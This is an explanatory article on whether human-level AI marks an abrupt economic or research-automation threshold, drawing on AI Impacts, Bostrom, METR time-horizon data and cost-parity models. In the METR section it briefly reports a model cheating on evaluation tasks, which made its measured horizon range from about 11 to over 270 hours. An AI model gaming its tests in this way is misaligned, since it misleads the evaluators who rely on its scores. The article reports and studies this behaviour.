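# Human-level AI as an economic and research-automation threshold

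## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs some stated set of tasks as well as people do. Forecasters predict when it will arrive, and companies name it as their goal. Human performance matters as a threshold because people now do most of the world's work, including AI research. Once a machine can match them at no greater cost, it can take their place, and the supply of machines can grow much faster than the supply of people. Steady progress in AI could then abruptly change how fast the economy grows, or how fast AI itself improves. Many critics object that human ability is just one point on a long curve, but this argument allows that AI may be no harder to bring up to human performance, or past it, than to any other level.

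### Three meanings of "human level"

The phrase "human-level AI" means little unless the writer specifies which tasks, which people and what cost. A program might summarise contracts better than most adults but worse than a good lawyer, and at a higher price than either would charge. People also use the phrase for three different kinds of threshold, and much of the disagreement about whether human level is special comes from switching between them.

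A *difficulty threshold* is a level of capability that takes unusual effort to reach or pass, or after which progress becomes unusually easy. The speed of sound was something like a difficulty threshold for aircraft, because drag climbs steeply as a plane approaches it and designers had to rethink the wing to fly faster. If AI research stalled for decades just below the ability of an average adult, there would be a difficulty threshold at human level.

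An *economic threshold* is the point at which AI does a task, a job or nearly all work as well as people do, at the same cost or less. It depends on wages as much as on engineering. If programmers' pay doubled, AI would cross the threshold on some programming tasks without improving.

The *research-automation threshold* is the point at which AI can do the work of AI researchers without them. Here AI must match a small group of specialists, and price matters less, since a laboratory may be willing to pay more than a researcher's salary to get results sooner.

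AI may not cross these points together. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, notes that AI could start to speed up its own development once it matches people at AI development, perhaps well before anyone recognises it as human-level in general. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with broadly human abilities; "Whether the thresholds arrive together" covers its competing definitions.) The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) says that anyone who predicts a phase change should name the milestone that triggers it and explain why. Fully automated AI research is one candidate milestone.

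### Two kinds of abrupt change

A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of earlier progress on the same measure. AI Impacts sizes a discontinuity by asking how many years at the old rate would have produced the same gain. The ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology; the group had verified around five. AI Impacts leaves out cases where a count goes from zero to one, as when a firm sells its first scooter of a new brand, because every new product would then count as an infinite leap.

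The answer depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of mass but, as far as AI Impacts could tell, not an obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) illustrates with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same history becomes an exponential curve when plotted as the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

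A *regime change* is a change in what drives or limits growth. For example, a delivery firm might have plenty of money for vans but too few drivers, so its deliveries grow only as fast as it can hire. Driving software improves a little each year, but the firm keeps its drivers until the software is good and cheap enough to replace them. From then on, deliveries grow as fast as the firm can buy vans. The growth of deliveries changes abruptly that year, even though the software improved gradually, with no breakthrough.

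Economists usually cite farming and industry as the large historical breaks. In "Economics Of The Singularity", an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the economist Robin Hanson expected machine intelligence at or above human level to bring a bigger break than either.

Three more terms come from economics. An input is a *complement* to another if it makes the other more valuable, as when satellite navigation makes a driver more useful. It is a *substitute* if it replaces the other, as when a self-driving van makes the driver unnecessary. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If a one percent rise in the price of coffee cuts sales by half a percent, the elasticity is −0.5.

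The elasticity that matters most for automation is the *elasticity of substitution*. If machine work becomes one percent cheaper relative to human work, and firms respond by using two percent more machine work per hour of human work, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, machines take a growing share of firms' spending as they get cheaper, and when it is below 1, their share shrinks and a larger share goes to people.

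### The argument, premise by premise

1. AI capability may rise smoothly through the human range.
2. People now do most work and direct nearly all research, so their performance and their wages are the standard that AI has to beat.
3. Past that standard, computing power can replace people, and its owners can expand it far faster than a population grows.
4. Replacement sets off either feedback, in which AI improves AI, or rapid deployment of a very large artificial workforce.
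5. So an abrupt change in growth or in the pace of research can follow without any difficult step along the way.

Smooth progress (1) is more a concession than a support for the claim. If AI instead leapt or stalled near human ability, an abrupt change could still happen, but for a different reason. "Whether human performance is unusually hard to reach or pass" examines the record of AI progress around that level.

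Human level matters in this argument because humans are the incumbents (2), not because of some deep property of human intelligence, which people often assume is the reason. AI Impacts, setting out the argument, writes, "There need not be any threshold in nature". If another species did the world's accounts, AI would be judged against that species' ability and price. Hanson, reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 on his blog Overcoming Bias, wrote that humans did most of the mental tasks worth doing, measured by economic value. In AI research, AI has begun to do some of these tasks. Ord lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms and a faster way to multiply matrices, and others that write code for new models or run experiments to improve them. "When AI becomes cheaper than a human worker, task by task" tests the premise for ordinary work, and "How far AI research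 is automated now" tests it for research.

The premise about computing power (3) contains two claims. The first is that supply can grow quickly. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while loading a copy of a program onto an existing machine takes far less time. "Copying, deployment and the speed of adoption" examines how much this difference matters when someone still has to build the machines. The second claim, that computing power really does replace people, is more fragile. If a job contains even a few necessary tasks that only people can do, computing power is a complement to those people, and they still limit how fast the work gets done. Economists call such a task a *weak link*, meaning that it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. "What happens when the last human tasks are automated" works through the mathematics.

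Under the premise about replacement (4), acceleration can come from feedback or from sheer numbers, so refuting the feedback argument refutes only half the premise. Much of the published argument concerns feedback, and AI Impacts makes a fair objection to it: positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that the world should expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They think this holds without any software feedback loop, and even if the growth of computing power for AI stops soon.

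Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, dispute the deployment half of the claim. They hold that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their main economic reason is that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use by firms and institutions, takes what they think will be decades. This is a serious objection to a sudden change in the whole economy, but a weaker one to a change inside AI laboratories, where the people who build the system are also its first users and don't have to persuade anyone else to adopt it. "When AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining" gives the formal condition for feedback, and "How fast the acceleration could be once it starts" discusses its speed.

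Conclusion (5) is a claim about what can happen. Someone could accept it and still expect slow change this century, for instance because AI takes over tasks one at a time and each adds only a little. "Whether the thresholds arrive together" and "What the evidence supports" discuss how likely an abrupt change is. The abrupt change is primarily a regime change. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that a fast enough loop would look much like one from the outside.

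### A threshold with no change of mechanism

Smooth progress can produce a sudden result. For decades, writers on AI have borrowed an example of this from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of those split other nuclei, and others escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The *multiplication factor*, written *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one.

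*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses a nuclear chain reaction to show that steady progress can have drastic results. The article is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the example, there are 1,000 neutrons at first, and each generation has 0.98 times as many neutrons as the last. About 133 remain after 100 generations, and none after 500. Adding a little uranium lets fewer neutrons escape, which raises the factor to 1.02. The same 1,000 neutrons then grow to about 7,200 after 100 generations and about 20 million after 500. The factor moves smoothly from just below one to just above it, and each neutron behaves as it did before.

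Even below the threshold, a single neutron in the pile sets off a chain whose total size is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). That makes 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If AI research resembled this, the same human effort would produce more and more progress as the threshold approached, and there would be signs of the crossing before it happened.

The other feature is that crossing the threshold does not determine how fast growth is. If each generation has 1.02 times as many neutrons as the last, their number doubles every 35 generations. That takes 35 seconds if a generation lasts a second, and about three years if it lasts a month. Ord takes the term *generation time* partly from this branch of physics and uses it for the time AI needs to complete one loop of improving its successor. He also allows for loops in which the gains fizzle out.

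The behavior of a uranium pile doesn't show whether AI research has a factor of this kind. In AI research, the factor would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement in AI brings about. It could change over time, since good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Physics also gives no reason for the factor to pass one at human level. It might do so earlier, with systems that are good at AI engineering and mediocre at everything else, or much later, or never. The If Anyone Builds It page predicts a threshold but acknowledges that no one knows where AI's thresholds lie.

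Gradual improvement can be enough to cross the economic threshold, without a chain reaction. AI Impacts offers a better analogy, in which boats improve bit by bit until one can reach the next island. The group doubts that such jumps in value are common, because people who foresee a large gain spend heavily to reach it early, and that spending offsets much of the gain. How far this argument applies to human labour depends on whether buyers of AI pay close to what it is worth to them or close to what it costs to run.

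### From Turing's pile to Bostrom's crossover

Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game, compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea they receive, while a smallish proportion are supercritical and may build a whole theory from one idea. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He said he did not offer this as a convincing argument, but the analogy places the critical point within the human range, with most people below it and a few above.

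The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, predicted in a single sentence that machines would cross both the research threshold and the labour threshold. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over the problems of science and people no longer needed to work.

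His better-known version is more demanding. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine that only matched a human, since it is easier to produce a human brain by ordinary reproduction. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth its cost, but replied that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for that figure. Bowden's objection applies only while the machine costs more than the person, and the economic threshold is the point at which it costs less.

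Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the research threshold a name in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which a system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by "work performed upon it by others", as quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter. He placed it after what he called the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with ordinary tools. That order makes sense because one artificial adult adds only one worker to a field that employs thousands, so reaching crossover takes many copies or a much better machine.

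Grace did not think Bostrom had shown that crossover would come soon after human level, and her example illustrates how far apart the two could be. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spent about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Nearly every firm that uses its own product has a similar feedback loop, but the effect is almost always too small to notice.

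In the Overcoming Bias review, Hanson objected to a narrower idea, a "local explosion" in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world within weeks. He could not see how a single team would innovate so much faster than everyone else combined. But he accepted there that smarter machines might greatly increase the growth rate of the whole economy, which is all the economic half of the claim requires.

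## Whether human performance is unusually hard to reach or pass

There are two familiar arguments against the premise that AI capability rises smoothly through the human range. The gap between chimpanzees and people suggests that a small step near human level might bring an enormous gain. On the other hand, language models learn from human writing, which suggests that their progress might stall near human level.

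### Chimpanzees and people

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The difference in achievement is far larger, since people build power stations while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If a modest biological change had such an effect, the returns to intelligence may jump somewhere near human level, and AI might make a similar jump there. One version of the argument attributes the human advantage mainly to brain size, which would mean that a developer could get a similar jump by running a program on more hardware.

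AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things people excel at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard it is unclear that people did disproportionately better than earlier hominids. Chimpanzees did not evolve under pressure to do algebra, so their failure at it is weak evidence of what a brain of that size could do. AI Impacts infers that someone who aimed for human-like success could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse. AI developers do aim for it when they train their systems directly on programming and mathematics, so they should expect to pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

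Human success may also depend more on groups than on individual brains. A person who grew up alone, without language, would not invent metalworking. People can work metal because they inherit what others worked out, and AI Impacts thinks that innovations such as language, which make groups smarter, might explain much of human success. Language could still be a threshold in that case, but AI systems that read and write fluently have already passed it, and they take in much of humanity's written record during training.

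AI Impacts points out that if extra computing power brought disproportionately large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time their systems came near human level. A leap would require a large reserve of computing power that they had somehow left unused. The group considers the brain-size argument weak but does not rule it out, and would take it more seriously if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at some mental ability that evolution plausibly selected for.

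### Learning from people, and learning without them

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text written mostly by people. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes along with human knowledge. According to the imitation-ceiling argument, a model might therefore improve quickly while it can still learn by copying people, then slow down near their level.

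A model trained only to imitate people can become somewhat more accurate than any one of them. Suppose three people each answer a type of question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of about 90 percent. A model that learns the most common answer from many writers can benefit in the same way. But this doesn't correct mistakes that most people share, and it cannot produce an answer that none of them could have found.

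Developers can get around the ceiling by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program, and a checker runs each attempt against a set of tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards. Nobody has to supply a solution for the model to copy, so the skill of the best human programmer doesn't limit what it can learn.

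Game-playing programs had already shown that this can work. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Its rating in 2017 was just below 3,500, about 600 points above the highest any person has reached.

A model must already solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve the problem reliably, because training has no success to reinforce if every attempt fails. The checker must also be fast and hard to fool. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics. But developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So the imitation ceiling remains a reasonable worry for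 work that nobody can score automatically.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

If human level were a natural barrier, AI progress should have slowed near that level in fields where AI has already surpassed people. AI Impacts measured AI's progress past human level in several fields, including chess, Go, and recognizing objects in photographs.

| Task | From first attempts to the bottom of the human range | Across the human range | Further progress, to 2020 |
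|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 14 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | more than 30 years | 3 years |
| ImageNet photographs | more than 14 years | 3 years | 5 years |

Chess has a long enough record to compare AI progress within and beyond the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of that range to 1957, when the first complete chess program had a beginner's rating of about 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but the best program's rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006, when it reached 2,902. By 2020 the top program was rated 3,558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 points a year beyond it. The first rate is rough because the starting rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not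 trace, but the two rates are close enough to rule out a large slowdown or leap at the level of the best players.

Go took a similarly long time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates beginner-level programs to 1987 at the latest and superhuman ones to 2017. Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. The ImageNet test gives a program five guesses at what a photograph shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. Part of the difference is that the gap between an untrained person and a trained one is much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion.

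Times from three years to almost fifty suggest that no general law determines how long AI takes to cross the range of human performance. The time depends on the task, the methods available and how much effort people put in. The sample is biased because it can include only tasks on which AI has completed the crossing. All three tasks also have clear scores, so they are poor guides to work that lacks them.

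The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, noted that gains in image recognition seemed to be flattening as programs approached or passed human accuracy. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, wrote that the AI error rate on such tasks tends to fall exponentially past a fixed human error rate. Both descriptions can fit the same data. If a program's error rate halves each year, from 16 percent to 8, 4 and 2, its accuracy rises from 84 percent to 92, 96 and 98, so the yearly gain shrinks from eight points to four to two. If people make mistakes 5 percent of the time, the program's accuracy seems to level off just as it reaches theirs, even though its error rate is still halving every year. This happens because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent and people are already close to that limit.

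The choice of scale is a problem well beyond image recognition. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a small gain in a benchmark score could mean a large gain in real capability, or the opposite. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. That weakens any claim that progress was perfectly smooth, but it matters less for the narrower finding that programs reached the level of the best human players and kept improving.

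### Passing skilled people at speeding up code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

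Models went from slightly below that human mark to far above it in eleven months. If progress was harder around a 4-times speed-up, the difficulty didn't last long. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same code is more informative. The human mark is what one skilled person does in a working day or less, and a team with a month would presumably do better.

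### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress across many tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *50 percent time horizon*: the length of task, in the time it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

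chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. An 80 percent horizon is always shorter. If *b* is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

No point on this scale is "human level", since the timings come mostly from people who finished the task. The measure shows whether AI gets stuck as tasks grow from minutes to hours to days of expert work, and so far it has not. Anthropic's summary of the METR figures puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours two years later. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its suite now includes much longer tasks.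 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* had already reported that pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This is plausible because a laboratory can multiply a small expense by ten, but not one that already takes half its budget. By late November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had also expected slower growth. In January 2026 her median forecast for the time horizon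 at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's older suite take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR therefore warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cheating can widen the uncertainty further, and a checker that a model can fool is also a problem for training. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's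 horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

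Equal multiples of human time do not always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in AI time horizons at short lengths came from using human time as the measure. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, and a barrier would appear as a sudden steepening.

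### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's original tasks are self-contained, mostly in software, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the task times knew little about each project beforehand, like new hires. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels. This unevenness, with AI far above people at some tasks and below them at others, is called *jaggedness*.

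The November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

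Such results show that AI is still below human level at these tasks. They don't show a barrier, which would require performance to stop or nearly stop improving over several generations of models. The best evidence of slower progress comes from records of work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared real-world figures from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of roughly 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

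An 80 percent success rate is a hard standard to meet on messy work. If a quarter of real requests are impossible as stated, no model can reach it at any task length, however capable it is. The trend also covers only a few months. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a one-week time horizon on METR's suite means a one-week horizon on office work.

The evidence against a barrier at human level is therefore strong where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker elsewhere. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that research judgement, discussed in "How far AI research is automated now", is a skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also takes seriously the possibility that research judgement needs an idea that more computing power and data cannot supply.

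### What a hard stretch would change

The economic argument can hold even if human performance is quite hard to reach. Suppose the delivery firm's driving software stalls for ten years because engineers cannot make it safe at night. The firm still replaces its drivers, but ten years later.

The delay might even make the change more abrupt. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first software good enough to replace people could run in far more copies. But firms would also have ten more years to reorganise around machines that do part of the job, so some of the gains would arrive gradually during the delay.

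A permanent barrier would be more serious. If AI could master every task that a computer can mark but no others, people would keep doing the rest, and the size of the economic change would depend on how well cheap machine work could substitute for scarce human judgement.

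## When AI becomes cheaper than a human worker, task by task

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system wants acceptable work for less money, however hard the system was to build. AI Impacts uses the term "human-competition threshold" for the point where AI becomes the better choice. It considers the argument that going from slightly worse than people to slightly better "could represent a step change in value generated". Technologies often overtake one another, but rarely something as widespread and important as people. AI Impacts still rates the argument as weak, because people and tasks vary too much for AI to overtake people at a single point. How much that variation matters depends on its size and on how fast AI gets cheaper.

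### The switch on a single task

Suppose a firm pays someone $100 to write a market report. It could instead have an AI system draft the report for $5 and pay a person $35 to check the draft. If the draft is good enough, the firm uses it. Otherwise someone writes the report from scratch for $100. If the chance of a good draft is *p*, the average cost is $40 + (1 − *p*) × $100, which drops below $100 once *p* passes 40 percent. In general, trying AI first pays when

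*a* + *c* < *p* × *w*

where *a* is the cost of running the AI, *c* is the cost of checking its work and *w* is what a person would charge for the whole task. At 39 percent the firm has a person write every report. At 41 percent it has AI draft every report, though the AI has barely changed.

The firm switches to AI all at once, but its savings start small and grow as the AI improves. It saves $1 a report at 41 percent and $20 at 60 percent, so "step change in value" is too strong a phrase for one employer and one task. Most of the savings come after the switch, though they can come quickly. If the full cost of using AI equals the wage today and falls by two-thirds in a year, the firm will by then be saving two-thirds of the wage. The AI seller's revenue jumps at the switch, because the firm goes from buying no drafts to buying one for every report.

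Checking costs far more than the AI in this example, so even free AI would lower the threshold only from 40 percent to 35. Checking can also be harder than it looks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

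The firm can stop checking drafts, the last human work on the task, when mistakes become rare enough. If a bad report that slips through costs the firm $1,000, a $35 check stops being worthwhile once about 96 percent of drafts are good.

At current prices, the same model can be past the economic threshold for one job and far short of it for another, depending on the wage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A job that involves reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $12. That is much less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs, but far too much for answering a routine customer email. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the cost of Fable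 5.2.

### From one task to many

The economy has many thousands of tasks, and the speed of the overall change depends on how close together they cross. A simple model shows how much. For each task, take the full cost of using AI at the required quality, including checking and failed attempts, and divide it by the cost of a person. AI is at parity when this ratio is 1. Suppose the ratio is *lognormal* across tasks, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. If *m* is the average of the base-10 logarithm and *s* is its standard deviation, then

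share of tasks past parity = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

If AI costs fall by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, *m* falls by 0.5 each year. The share of tasks past parity rises from 10 to 90 percent as *m* falls by 2.56 × *s*, so the transition takes 2.56 × *s* / 0.5 years. That is about five years if *s* is one order of magnitude and about one year if *s* is 0.2 orders.

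| Years before or after the median task reaches parity | Share past parity, *s* = 1 | Share past parity, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | 16% | almost none |
| 1 year before | 31% | less than 1% |
| At parity | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 69% | more than 99% |
| 2 years after | 84% | almost all |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. AI improves at the same steady pace in both columns. In the second, an observer a year before the midpoint would see almost no tasks past parity and might reasonably conclude that AI was an economic disappointment. The model counts every task equally and ignores the limits set by tasks that AI can't yet do, so it does not forecast growth.

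Robin Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article illustrates the same point by picturing tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones, such as gourmet cooking, on high ground. Machines are an ocean that rises as they get cheaper or smarter. If the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expected a plateau if the first cheap smart machines were emulations of human brains, since an emulation would be about as good as a person at most things. This reason doesn't apply to today's language models, which are not emulations and have much more uneven abilities.

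In a reply, the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, doubted that the plateau is flat. It guessed that machines would need at least a decade, maybe two, to progress through the range of human ability, from household service to rocket science. It also pointed out that computing was getting cheaper much faster than robot bodies, so office workers might lose their jobs to machines before manual workers do.

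Hanson later argued against a plateau on historical grounds. Hanson (2015) wrote in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years, while machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. That suggests jobs vary greatly in the computing power needed to displace them and are spread fairly evenly across that range. This is the best evidence for a wide spread, but it comes from a period when programmers had to write separate software for each job. The supply of programmers may have kept displacement steady, regardless of how widely computing needs varied.

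Even a wide spread doesn't guarantee a slow change when costs fall this fast. In the model above, a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude gives a transition of about 15 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and growth, notes that automation will be slow only if some tasks need many orders of magnitude more resources than others. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes an even spread: beyond a starting level, each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks until none are left. This assumption is a reasonable default, but it rules out a plateau.

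### Objections to a sudden crossing

AI Impacts objects that "competing with humans" isn't a threshold, because people's skill levels vary so much. In chess, for example, AI took a long time to cross the range of human skill. In a labour market, however, people with different skills also charge different prices. Suppose one translator charges three times as much as another for work that the client considers equally good. At the pace in the model, an AI that has just undercut the more expensive translator will undercut the cheaper one about a year later. The objection is stronger where a lower price can't make up for lower quality. Someone on trial for murder, for instance, may want the best available lawyer even if an average one charges a tenth of the fee.

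Even compared with one particular worker, AI would be better at some tasks and worse at others, so AI Impacts sees no sharp threshold there either, unless an employer has to choose between them. The model's standard deviation, *s*, measures this variation across tasks. The usual reply is that a single general system can pass people at many tasks at once, but this happens only if the tasks were already close to each other, even though generality makes them improve together. If a developer saves up a year of cost reductions and releases them in one model, the share of tasks past parity goes from 10 to about 89 percent when *s* is 0.2, but only to about 22 percent when *s* is 1.

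People and machines can also work together, which should make any crossing of the cost threshold more gradual. A firm can automate part of a worker's job, as satellite navigation does for drivers. But human review can stop adding value as the AI improves. For example, a reviewer might catch half of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrule 2 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, review cuts the error rate to 11.6 percent. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, review raises the error rate to about 3 percent, and the firm is still paying the reviewer. AI Impacts also concedes that some machine advantages can't be transferred to a person. A computer that thinks quickly but drives unsafely can't make a human driver think quickly.

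The remaining objection is that heavy early spending offsets much of any large payoff. AI Impacts argued this about boats and islands, and also illustrates it with guns. Suppose guns currently shoot at 100 metres a second, and a gun that shot at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that shot at just under 500. Makers would be willing to produce the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much. When they succeeded, the speed of guns might jump sharply, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so neither side would see a large jump in value.

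Something like this happens in AI. Developers spend enormous sums before earning revenue, and customers use expensive models for valuable work long before they are cheap enough for ordinary work. Both smooth the transition. But most of the cost of an AI model comes before the first customer uses it, whereas each extra gun costs money to make. Once several firms have models of similar quality, competition can push the price towards the cost of running them, and buyers then get the gain that the gun buyer didn't. The argument also concerns net value, so it doesn't rule out workers losing their jobs to the machine. Employers will switch whether or not the developer recovers its investment.

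### What tests of real work show

The broadest measurement comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026), which tested 41 language models on realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from a US government catalogue of job tasks. Workers with relevant experience gave more than 60,000 ratings of the results on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that the work was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. The models reached that level 60 percent of the time. They matched an average worker about 50 percent of the time and beat one 27 percent of the time.

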